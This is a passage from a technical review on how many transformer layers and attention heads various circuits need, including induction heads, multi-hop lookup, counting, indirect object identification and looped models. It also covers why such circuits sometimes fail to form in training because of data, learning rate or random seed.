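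One attention layer followed by an MLP of fixed size still can't compute parity for strings of every length. Hsu and Xu cite a proof by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga that uses sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer. Parity has sensitivity n on a string of n bits, because every flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity of that architecture grows only about as fast as the square root of n. Register labels are probably far less sensitive than parity, since changing one word of a contract rarely turns it into a chat.

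### When layers replace heads

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a single attention-only layer needs at least m heads to follow a chain of m lookups, by encoding a parity problem as a chain. For two lookups, they turn the bits 1 and 0 into the sequence `a 1 b 0 ? a ?`. The earlier "?" is followed by "a", and the earlier "a" by "1", so the two-hop answer is 1, the parity of the two bits. If the second bit were 1, the sequence would be `a 1 b 0 ? b ?`, and the answer would be 0, the value after the earlier "b". A layer that could follow every such chain could therefore compute two-bit parity, which requires at least two heads.

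Unlike the proof about messages between Alice and Bob, this one applies to short inputs. It shows that 30 heads in one layer can't follow 31 hops in a sequence of only 123 tokens. Even 31 heads may be too few, because the number of heads in the known one-layer solutions grows exponentially with the number of hops. Sanford and colleagues solve the same task with only six layers of one head each, so here a few layers can replace many heads. It is still unknown whether some named function needs exponentially many heads in one layer but only a modest number spread over a few layers.

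### Matching several tokens at once

An ordinary induction head searches for a match to a single token, but a model continues a stock legal phrase better if it searches for places where the last several tokens all match. Researchers study this with Markov chains of order k, random sequences in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the previous k symbols. A k-th order induction head attends to the positions where the k preceding symbols are the same as the last k symbols of the sequence.

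The most direct circuit has two layers, with k heads in the first. One head fetches the previous symbol, another fetches the one before that, and so on, and then the second layer compares the results. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) also gives a circuit with one head per layer. Each layer doubles the stretch of symbols that a position has information about, and a last layer does the matching, so the number of layers grows only like log₂ k. (This argument requires ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 1 layers. The paper's formula is one lower, which would leave a single layer for k = 1.)

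The paper also proves a limit for attention-only models, assuming that attention in every layer before the last depends only on position, not on the symbols there. If the number of heads plus one, multiplied across those earlier layers, is k − 2 or less, the last layer can't contain a k-th order induction head. Spreading heads across more layers can therefore reduce the total needed to avoid this limit. For k = 28, a two-layer model needs at least 26 heads in its first layer, but a four-layer model needs only two in each of its first three layers. The limit also means that a two-layer model with one head per layer can't form a k-th order induction head in its last layer for any k of 4 or more.

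*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) nevertheless constructs a model with two layers and one head per layer that works for every k. The two results differ because this model has an MLP and layer normalization (a step that rescales vectors to a standard length) between its attention layers, while the limit is proved only for models with neither. The assumption about attention doesn't explain the difference, because this model's first layer also attends by position alone.

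Suppose k = 3 and the latest symbols are "a b a c", with "c" the current one. The first head combines the three symbols before "c" into one vector, with weights of 3, 9 and 27 from nearest to farthest. The vector then has 3 + 27 = 30 for "a" and 9 for "b". The MLP can identify the oldest symbol because its weight of 27 is greater than the other two weights combined. It removes that 27 and adds 1 for the current symbol, which leaves 3 for "a", 9 for "b" and 1 for "c". This vector represents the last three symbols, "b a c". At any earlier position right after "b a c", the first head has produced a vector with 9 for "a", 27 for "b" and 3 for "c", which is three times as large. Once layer normalization has made their lengths equal, the two vectors match, and the second head attends to that position.

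The construction needs more bits per number as k grows, and the paper's proof that training finds a solution covers only k = 1 in a simplified model. In the experiments in *Transformers on Markov Data*, however, standard transformers with one head per layer learned chains of order 4 with two layers and order 8, the highest tested, with three. Earlier researchers had concluded that models with one head per layer couldn't get past order 1. The newer experiments trained for longer, so the earlier models probably failed because they needed more training, not more heads.

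Even the attention-only limit hardly restricts published models. Pythia-70M has six layers of eight heads, so the product is 9⁵ = 59,049, and the theorem excludes only phrases longer than about 59,000 tokens.

### Dividing a fixed budget among heads

So far, each extra head has made the model larger. Engineers often divide a fixed number of coordinates among the heads instead, as in Pythia-70M. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations of the form "this token should attend to that one" a layer can store with a given total key dimension (the number of heads times the size of each key). He proves that the total key dimension must grow in proportion to the number of relations divided by the model's width, apart from logarithmic factors.

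Dividing the total among several heads helps even when every token has only one target. If there are many more tokens than coordinates, their vectors overlap, so a query that should match one key also partly matches others. This interference grows with the number of relations a head stores. Dividing the relations among several small heads can keep the interference in each head low. The benefit depends on some competition between scores, because if the model added up the scores from all heads, the small heads would be equivalent to one large head.

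Most of Adler's analysis uses a simplified model that takes the highest score from any head. In that model, the best number of heads grew in proportion to the number of tokens divided by the width. The advantage of several heads persisted when he used ordinary attention weights, added value vectors, and trained a full one-layer transformer with fixed token vectors from GPT-2. These experiments all used a single layer, so they don't show how much handling relations in one layer reduces what another layer must handle.

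Hsu and Xu found another task that two heads do more efficiently than one. One linear readout of the output must recover the smallest number in a list, and another must recover the largest. Two heads need little width, but a single head needs a width or precision that grows with the length of the list and the range of the numbers. For 1,000 numbers between one and a million, the single head's width multiplied by roughly the number of bits per coordinate must be at least 499. A head with 64 coordinates of 16 bits exceeds that, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single head of that size.

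Adler's result supports a weaker version of the argument from size. A small layer can't store as many relations as a large one, however it is trained, but its size doesn't determine which relations it will lack. A small model could keep the relations that mark legal prose and drop others. If it drops the legal ones, it does so because relations compete for capacity.

### More attention functions than heads

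Counting heads also understates how many different lookups a model can learn. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model spreads several attention functions over fewer heads, much as it can store more features than it has coordinates.

The head described earlier can't distinguish "keep … in mind" from "keep … at bay". Separate heads could handle the two phrases, but a model may need to handle more such phrases than it has heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that Anthropic's first toy model of attention head superposition used this kind of conflict to force the heads to share the work.

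In a later experiment, described in *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic trained a model with two heads to reproduce the combined output of five artificial attention functions. The model learned how much of each function to put in each head, and the result closely resembled the way small networks represent more features than they have coordinates. The functions shared heads when each copied only a few features, and tended not to when each copied many. Anthropic presented this as preliminary work, and the model received the correct attention patterns as input rather than having to learn them.

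The evidence from language models is more indirect. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that many heads often seem to do the same thing on some part of the data, and argues that models probably store more kinds of facts than they have heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into simpler learned units, about 25 per cent of which are spread over several heads. The paper also notes that some heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" help with acronyms, copying and comparing numbers as well.

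Sharing heads doesn't contradict the parity theorem, which requires a correct answer for every input. A language model can work despite some errors, especially if it seldom uses the shared functions at the same time. For this reason, the same heads might handle cues for contracts and cues for chats well, though that is a conjecture. Induction seems to be an exception, since single heads mostly carry it out. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* doesn't settle why some functions have their own head while others share.

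## Small transformers trained with different numbers of layers and heads

Researchers who train their own small models can vary the number of layers or heads while keeping the data the same. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 and found induction heads in a two-layer model but not in a one-layer model. Olsson and colleagues found the same difference in a larger collection of models, then changed the architecture to find out what the one-layer models lacked.

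### What a one-layer model lacks

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss (the penalty for poor predictions) at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss, during the short period of training in which induction heads formed. The one-layer model never gained much. In the other models, the gain then stayed at about the same level, whether the model was large or small. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the gain disappeared.

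One-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore gave one-layer models the missing information directly. Normally, the key at each position in the first layer comes from the token at that position alone. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes in the key of the previous position:

new key at position j = s × (key at position j) + (1 − s) × (key at position j − 1)

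Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. If s is close to 0, the key at "Byron" in "Ada Byron met Ada" is nearly the one that "Ada" would normally have. A head at the final "Ada" whose query matches the normal key for "Ada" therefore attends to "Byron" and can copy it without needing an earlier layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire the gain from context, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than usual. Smearing the keys adds only one trained number per head, so the models were hardly any larger than before. Without smearing, the one-layer models had lacked the step that brings information about the previous token into the key. This fits the proof about Alice and Bob, which relies on the key not containing that information.

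### Choosing between rules

An induction head applies the same rule to every text. A model that continues contracts one way and chats another has to work out from the context which rule to apply. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) studied a simple task of this kind in *Selective Induction Heads*.

In their sequences, each symbol depends on the symbol a certain number of places earlier. This distance, the lag, stays the same within a sequence but varies between sequences, and the model has to infer it. Suppose each letter tends to be the next one in the alphabet after the letter one lag earlier. In "a p b q c r", neighbouring letters don't fit this rule but letters two places apart do, so the lag is two. The next letter should be "d", because "c" is two places before it.

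The researchers worked out weights for a three-layer attention-only model that does the task. At each position, the first layer compares how well each possible lag explains the current symbol. The second layer adds up this evidence over the sequence, and the third uses the totals to attend to the symbol at the right distance. Trained three-layer models had attention patterns very similar to this model's in the first and third layers, but added up the evidence somewhat differently in the second.

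Two-layer models failed with three possible lags, whether they had one or three heads in either layer. Models with more than three layers did no better than models with three. Having too few heads did much less harm. The hand-built model uses one second-layer head for each possible lag, because a single head would have to ignore most of the sequence to keep the evidence for different lags apart. With five possible lags, trained models with fewer than five heads in that layer still learned the task, and adding heads improved their accuracy only until they had five. Trained models with one head also did better than the hand-built version with one head, because they packed the evidence together in a way the researchers couldn't decipher.

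The two-layer models failed in these experiments, but that doesn't prove that two layers can't be enough. The models had no MLPs, and in the constructions for Markov chains described earlier, an MLP between two attention layers performed computation that otherwise required more layers or heads. The researchers also used only one learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), and the choice of learning rate can determine whether a model succeeds at a task like this.

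### Finding the right name

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models (width 8, no MLPs) on a symbolic version of the 26-head circuit's task, which is to name the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary. Each input has two different names from a set of six, followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model must give the name that appeared only once. For example, the answer to "John Mary John" is "Mary".

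| Layers | Heads per layer | Size of each head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | About 50% probability on each of the two names |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Always correct |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | About as good as one layer with two heads |

The smallest model that succeeded had one layer and two heads. Its heads were half the size, so it had exactly as many attention weights as the model that failed. Its success therefore came from having a second head, not from more parameters.

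One head isn't enough if it raises each name's score in proportion to the attention that name receives. In a one-layer model, the relative attention on two positions depends only on which names are there. For "Mary" to score highest after "John Mary John", the "Mary" in second place must receive more attention than both occurrences of "John" together. Likewise, "John" can score highest after "John Mary Mary" only if the "John" in first place receives more attention than both occurrences of "Mary" together. The two conditions can't both hold, because each of the first two names would have to receive more attention than the other. A head that lowers names' scores could lower the repeated name's score more, but both names would then score below the four that don't appear.

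With two heads, the model can do both jobs. Adhikari found that one head mostly added the correct and incorrect names to the residual stream, while the other mostly added the correct name and subtracted the incorrect one. The incorrect name cancels out in the sum:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The two-layer model used composition instead. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100 per cent. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93 per cent, and removing it from the keys reduced it by about 27 per cent. Models with different architectures can therefore use different circuits for the same task.

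This experiment doesn't show that two heads, rather than 26, are enough for English. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so there were no new ones to test the model on, and each name always appeared in one of the same three places. Without information about position, the two-head model was right only about 70 per cent of the time. Natural sentences vary far more than these sequences and could require well over two heads.

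### Counting with attention or with the MLP

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained models with one layer and one head, and varied the width and the number of MLP neurons. The models had to output how often each symbol in a sequence occurs, so the answer for "A B D D B B" is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Most of the experiments used sequences of 10 symbols from an alphabet of 32.

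A model can count by comparison, where the head attends to copies of the current symbol and a single MLP neuron reads off how many there are. It can also keep an inventory, where the head blends the whole sequence together and the MLP needs a neuron for each of the 32 symbols to pick out the current symbol's amount.

For a model with standard attention, counting by comparison depends on whether the sequence starts with a blank marker. If a head attends only to copies of the current symbol, its output is the same average for two copies as for five, because attention weights add up to one. But if the marker receives as much attention as one copy, its share is 1/2 when there is one copy, 1/3 when there are two and 1/4 when there are three, so the share encodes the count. A trained model with the marker, a width of 45 and only two MLP neurons was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Models without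 the marker came close to perfect accuracy only when their width and number of neurons were each about as large as the number of symbols.

Someone who tested only models without the marker might have concluded that counting needs 32 neurons. Adding a second layer had little effect on the width and number of neurons the models needed, so depth was not the main limit in this task. Large size wasn't enough either, since language models with up to 8 billion parameters couldn't do the task reliably without writing out intermediate steps.

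When a model's width is smaller than the number of symbols, the symbols' vectors overlap and their counts mix. Some models still counted almost perfectly, because the answer is a whole number and small errors don't change it. Language models' vocabularies are also much larger than their widths.

### Depth with a fixed number of parameters

Adding layers normally adds parameters, so a deeper model may do better only because it is bigger. To avoid this problem, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, made the MLPs smaller as they added layers. They trained models of three sizes on about 131 billion tokens of web text. The table shows the models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

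| Parameters | Heads per layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | Best model | Deepest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41M | 8 | 45.7 | 31.1 | 28.8 (5 layers) | 29.6 (7 layers) |
| 134M | 8 | 33.6 | 22.3 | 18.1 (12 layers) | 19.2 (32 layers) |
| 374M | 64 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 14.4 (24 layers) | 14.7 (32 layers) |

Adding a second layer brings by far the largest improvement, and neither more parameters nor more heads make up for its absence. The two-layer model with 41 million parameters beats the one-layer model with 134 million, and the two-layer model with 134 million parameters and 16 heads in total beats the one-layer model with 374 million parameters and 64 heads. One would expect this if composition between heads is important for predicting ordinary text, although Petty and colleagues didn't look for circuits.

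The models were also trained further on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts. One task is to translate sentences into a formal notation. A test sentence might use "hedgehog" as an object when the word appeared in training only as a subject. The largest one-layer model got 21.5 per cent right, while the smallest two-layer model got 58.2 per cent. Accuracy levelled off after four to six layers. More layers didn't help with new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting than in training, though these seem most likely to need them. Even the deepest models mostly failed on such sentences.

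Such experiments can easily suggest a false threshold in the number of layers, as results from another task, turning active sentences into passive ones, show. In models with 41 million parameters, accuracy rose from 28 per cent with four layers to 90 per cent with five. But in models with 374 million, it was 90 per cent with four layers, 19 per cent with six and 84 per cent with eight. These figures come from single runs and count only exact matches.

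The design separates depth from the number of parameters but not from the total number of heads, because each added layer also adds heads. It also makes the MLPs of deep models very small, which probably explains why the deepest models got worse. A more recent comparison in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It finds that, of two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, not counting the token vectors, the one with 36 layers is consistently better than the wider one with 9. It doesn't report at what depth adding layers stops helping.

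### Using the same layers again

A looped transformer repeats its layers by feeding the last layer's output back into the first. This adds successive steps without adding weights or heads. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) tested looped models on the chains of lookups described earlier, with 32 hops in sequences of 256 letters. There were four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

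| Distinct layers | Accuracy when used once | Accuracy when looped to six layers in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 99.6% | – |

A single layer used six times did as well as six separate layers, which have six times as many weights in total. So for this task, the small models had enough weights and heads but too few successive steps. Looping a layer is a more general version of the smeared-key experiment, since it adds computation without making the model larger.

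But depth is not always enough. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models the arrows linking the 16 points of a ring, in shuffled order, and asked which point lies a given number of steps from the start. At their main learning rate, no model that applied eight layers or fewer solved the task. A four-layer model looped eight times solved it in all five runs, but an ordinary model with 32 separate layers never did, despite having eight times as many parameters.

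The ordinary model could do the task, succeeding in four of five runs when the researchers lowered the learning rate to three tenths of its original value. When they lowered it to one tenth, each model succeeded in only one of five runs. Failure at a single learning rate is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture can represent. This also weakens the evidence from D'Angelo and colleagues that two layers are too few, because they used only one learning rate, although they tested four combinations of heads, which makes a chance failure less likely.

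Sesodia and colleagues then used linear probes, simple readouts trained on a model's activations, to find the layer at which each point along the path became readable at the position just before the answer. For a path of four steps, the points became readable one after another in the looped model, a few layers apart. In the successful 32-layer model, no point after the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and all four became readable between layers 26 and 30. The earlier layers may have done useful work at other positions, but a trained model's depth is still a poor guide to how many layers its circuit needs.

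### Semantic roles at four sizes

The experiments so far change one or two dimensions of a model. In most studies of language models of different sizes, all the dimensions increase together. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested whether the models represent who did what to whom. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and a question such as "Who took a walk?", the model must mark the words that answer the question.

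In the main test, the researchers froze the trained layers and adjusted only the token vectors and a simple readout. For comparison, they ran the same test on a model whose layers had random weights. In a stricter test, they adjusted only the readout and the vector of the token that separates the question from the sentence. The scores below measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

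| Parameters (without token vectors) | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Random layers | Trained layers | Gain from training in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 2 | 128 | 2 | 24.2 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| 3.2M | 4 | 256 | 4 | 25.3 | 39.6 | +0.5 |
| 18.9M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 25.5 | 43.6 | +2.7 |
| 56.7M | 8 | 768 | 12 | 26.1 | 44.7 | +3.6 |

In the main test, training helped at every size, and the benefit grew gradually from about 12 to 19 points. The stricter test seems to show a threshold between four and six layers, because only the two larger models had a statistically significant gain. But when Griffiths and Musolesi fitted probes directly to each layer, without adjusting the model, they found information about semantic roles in all four models. They suggest that the smaller models failed the stricter test because a single adjustable token couldn't pass on enough information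 about the task, which would make the apparent threshold an effect of the measurement.

Even a real threshold in this series would not show whether layers or heads were responsible, because the number of layers, the width and the number of heads rise together at every step. The paper's training settings also differ in learning rate, batch size, dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) and number of training samples, although it describes depth and width as the only things that vary. The largest model was still improving when training ended. The corpus, the vocabulary and the size of each head (64 coordinates) were the same throughout, so they cannot explain differences between the models. Separating the remaining factors would require training other combinations, such as a two-layer model with a width of 768 and 12 heads.

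The smaller models also seemed to rely on a few neurons for a function that the larger ones spread more widely or duplicated. Griffiths and Musolesi removed neurons that responded selectively to agents, the people or things that perform an action, before training the models on the questions. This lowered the score for agents by 2.9 points in the smallest model but raised it by 14.4 points in the largest. Each figure comes from one run, so the exact sizes are unreliable. However, they found a similar trend in Pythia, using a slightly different method and five runs per model. Removing such neurons lowered the 70M model's score by 8.3 points and had no clear effect on the 410M model.

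### From toy tasks to natural text

A successful toy model shows that its architecture can hold a circuit for the toy task. But it is trained only on that task, while a language model learns from text in which a given circuit may seldom be useful. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests whether transformers trained on general text can answer questions about birth years that require following a link in the input and then retrieving the year. Most models stayed near the guessing rate of one third. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question. Six layers are enough for 32 hops in a model trained for that purpose, so these models are unlikely to have failed because they had too few layers.

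Some toy results point the other way. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* tested models with two to five layers and found that more hops required more layers. But each model got only the amount of data that had been enough for a 12-layer model, so the shallow ones might have done better with more data.

On ordinary text, extra steps of computation account for only part of the benefit of adding layers. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a six-layer model has a loss 0.161 nats lower than a three-layer one, and that running the three layers twice recovers 0.057 nats, or 35 per cent, of that difference. The rest presumably comes from the additional weights. Saunshi and colleagues also found that looped language models predicted text less well than equally deep models with separate layers, but came much closer to them on reasoning tasks than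 on tasks that depend on memorized facts. Register detection probably depends more on remembering which words and constructions belong to which situations than on long chains of reasoning. If so, a small model's performance on it is more likely to be limited by too few weights than by too few steps.

The task with unknown lags involves roughly the steps that register-conditioned prediction would need, because the model has to collect evidence throughout the text and then use the total to predict what comes next. Three attention layers were enough for this task, which would leave three of Pythia-70M's six layers for processing cues that span several tokens.

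## Circuits that fail to form although the architecture could hold them

Programmers often begin a Python function with a docstring, a description that lists the function's arguments in order. If a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has described `load` and `size`, the next name should be `files`. In one set of small open-source models, a four-layer attention-only model predicts the right name about 75 per cent of the time. The three-layer model can't do the task, so the circuit seems to need a fourth layer.

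Researchers traced the circuit and found two chains of heads that meet in the last layer. In the function's definition, one head copies "size" to the comma after it, and a head in the next layer copies it from there to the position of "files". In the docstring, a previous-token head and an induction head find the name described last, "size", and bring it to the position where the next name should appear. Heads in the final layer then match the two copies of "size" and copy "files" from the definition. Each chain has three steps, counting the final match, so three layers should be enough.

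In the discussion of this result, one of the researchers attributed the three-layer model's failure to coincidence and expected it to succeed with more width or more heads. The maker of the models noted that they were only 512 wide and had trained on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code. He thought the three-layer model might have had too little data or capacity, even though it was technically capable of the task. The researchers later found that three-layer models with MLPs did the task easily, but MLPs add parameters and computation, so this doesn't show what the attention-only model lacked. Retraining that model with different random starting weights, more Python or a greater width would help separate the explanations.

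The researchers chose the task in a way that makes coincidence more likely. They searched code for examples on which the four-layer model did much better than the three-layer one, and such a search also picks out abilities that one model happened to learn and the other didn't. They also explained only part of the ability. On a harder version of the task, the model was right 42 per cent of the time when they disrupted every head except the eight they had identified, compared with 56 per cent for the whole model and 17 per cent for guessing.

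### One architecture, two ways of training

The evidence of a training failure is much stronger when the same architecture fails with one training method and succeeds with another. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained models with two layers of four heads each to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the models got less than 1 per cent right. A model with 12 layers of eight heads each did no better.

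The two-layer architecture reached 100 per cent accuracy when the training examples initially included the intermediate steps of the calculation. The researchers then removed these steps a few at a time, until only the question and the answer remained. In the resulting model, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store their products at different positions. Second-layer heads then collect the products needed for each digit of the answer.

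With ordinary training, the model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle, which depend on many products at once. Its loss on the middle digits stopped falling. Adding the running sum behind each digit as a training target also fixed the problem, without showing the model any written steps. Two layers are enough for this multiplication, but someone who had seen only the results of ordinary training might have concluded that it needs more than 12.

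### How much data a specialized head needs

The amount of training data can also produce a threshold in a fixed architecture. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained BERT-Small from scratch on datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, with five runs per dataset size. BERT-Small has four layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 512. Like other BERT models, it learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

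They then tested whether any head had specialized in grammar. In a common form of grammatical analysis, every word except the main one depends on another word, called its parent. In "The dog barked", the parent of "The" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" is "barked". For each word, the researchers treated the other word with the strongest attention link to it as the head's prediction of the parent. They scored these predictions on 1,000 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and reported the best head's accuracy.

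As the dataset grew, this score rose sharply within a limited range of sizes, and the model's errors on new text also changed abruptly. The four most frequent grammatical relations all appeared at about the same dataset size. More training on a small dataset didn't help. Every run could last 10,000 steps, or 2,560 passes through the smallest dataset and about 43 through the largest, but the models with little data soon began to overfit, learning details of the training text that don't carry over to new text. So these models lacked grammatical heads even though they had as many layers and heads as the models that formed them.

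To explain the sharp change, Catteau and colleagues analyzed a simpler task with one attention layer. Each sequence consists of random vectors with D coordinates, and one of them, at a random position, also contains a signal. The model has to return that vector. Each head h has a single trainable vector k_h and gives each token x the score

score = (k_h · x) / √D

The head turns these scores into attention weights in the usual way, and the model averages the outputs of its heads.

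In one version of the task, the signal has two parts. One part is the same in every sequence, and the other changes sign at random from sequence to sequence. Two identical heads can both use the constant part. But a head that matches the positive version of the changing part gives a low score to the negative version, so the heads have to specialize, one in each sign, to use that part.

Whether the two heads separate depends on the ratio of training sequences to coordinates, N/D. As N and D grow together, the change becomes perfectly sharp at a critical value of this ratio. Both heads use only the constant part when the ratio is below that value, but above it they separate and the error on new sequences falls. If the critical ratio were 3, for example, a task with 2,000 coordinates would need 6,000 sequences and one with 4,000 would need 12,000. The actual value depends on signal strength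 and on regularization, the penalty that training places on large weights.

When the penalty is weak, there is an intermediate phase in which the heads' vectors move apart, but neither lines up with the changing part of the signal. The heads differ because they have fitted accidental patterns in the training sequences, not because they have learned anything useful. A researcher could easily mistake their distinct attention patterns for two functions, so a claim that heads have specialized needs a test on new data.

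In another version of the task, the signal has several parts of different strengths. The heads learn the strongest part first, and each weaker part requires more data. If register cues behave the same way, a model could have plenty of heads and still miss a cue that is subtle or rare in its training text. This is a conjecture, since the analysis covers only random vectors.

The same mathematics connects the amount of data to training time. With a very strong penalty, both the critical ratio and the moment when specialized heads appear in training depend on how steeply the loss curves downward near zero weights. Language models usually see new text at every step, so a circuit that appears suddenly during training may have formed because the model had seen more data, rather than because it had trained for more steps.

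The calculations use a method from statistical physics that researchers haven't fully justified for problems of this kind, although the results agreed with simulations that used thousands of coordinates. The BERT experiment doesn't prove that the change is perfectly sharp in real models. It also used only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would need more or less data.

### A threshold for copying

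Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derive a threshold for how much training data a model needs to form a head that copies the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit. Their model has one layer and one head, and must output the preceding token at every position. The architecture can do this, and the threshold is the number of training sequences at which copying becomes the better solution.

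The Bayesian theory starts with how likely random weights are to produce each attention pattern, then updates these probabilities on the training data. At the start, spreading attention evenly over the sequence is much more likely than attending to the previous token, but every training sequence adds evidence for the previous-token pattern. In the main example, that pattern becomes the more probable of the two at about 300 sequences. The most probable pattern then changes directly from one to the other, without passing through the patterns in between.

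Networks trained with Adam, a standard training method, changed at the predicted threshold. The threshold rises with sequence length because longer sequences contain more wrong positions to attend to. By the paper's approximate formula, going from 25 to 50 tokens increases the number of sequences needed by a factor of two to three.

The jump depends on how the head turns scores into weights. In linear attention, a simplified version without the usual normalization (softmax), the copying pattern develops gradually. With standard attention, Lavie and colleagues find no sign of the jump beforehand, so a model just below the threshold looks the same as one that could never copy.

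Their tokens are random and independent, and the theory assumes a very wide model. Language models train on far more than 300 sequences, and previous-token heads are useful in almost all of them. This kind of threshold is therefore more likely to matter for patterns that are rare in the training data.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Even with the same architecture and amount of data, one training run can form a circuit while another doesn't. The random seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As the researchers added layers or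 heads, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

An invented example shows how this can create a false threshold. Suppose models of six sizes can all hold a circuit, but the chance that a training run forms it rises with size from 5 to 98 per cent. A laboratory trains one model of each size. For each size, the last column gives the chance that all smaller models fail to form the circuit while that model and all larger ones succeed.

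| Parameters | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance of a clean threshold at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 5% | – |
| 200M | 15% | 4% |
| 400M | 40% | 20% |
| 800M | 70% | 30% |
| 1.6B | 90% | 13% |
| 3.2B | 98% | 1% |

The laboratory has a 68 per cent chance of seeing a clean size threshold, even though every model is large enough to hold the circuit. A second laboratory could easily find the threshold at a different size. Ten runs per size would make the gradual rise in the success rate much easier to see, but there would still be a 60 per cent chance that all ten runs at the smallest size fail.

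The clusters in Zhao and colleagues' experiments remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers, so they aren't just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The paper also reports what may be a real minimum size. Highly successful runs at addition first appeared at three layers in models with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in models with six layers. But 200 failed runs can't prove that an architecture is incapable. If each run had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 200 would fail about 13 per cent of the time, and a better training method might raise the chance of success.

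Increasing the share of relevant training data can have much the same effect as using a larger model. In another experiment, the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then trained the model from 80 random seeds on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs failed to answer in the required format. At 10 per cent the runs split into two clusters, and above 20 per cent they all performed at least about as well as guessing. A model three times as large reached that level consistently at 10 per cent.

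*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on standard tests, except for two at 410 million parameters whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. But the runs often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

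In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same runs on single prompts. One prompt gives a string and then repeats it up to the last token, which the model must supply. Depending on the seed, some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average. Models learned to solve different prompts within one task at different times, so success on one prompt is weak evidence of a general ability. An average over many questions can therefore be stable even when individual behaviours depend heavily on chance. Claims about circuits usually concern one behaviour, so comparing single runs is especially risky.

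Baherwani and colleagues also examined what changed when a model first solved a prompt. They took the last saved version that still failed and made up to 16 of its heads attend to the same places as in the next saved version. This change alone recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version already had the layers and heads it needed, and nearly everything else, but its heads attended to the wrong places.

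The random seed can determine how many of its attention layers a model uses. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), some two-layer models needed their second attention layer to sort numbers, while others with the same architecture did not.

### Size can make a circuit easier to find

All these cases are compatible with a weaker version of the argument from size, that extra layers or heads may make training more likely to find a circuit that a small model could also hold. The rising success rates in the addition task and in Pythia fit this claim, though in Pythia width and parameter count also increase.

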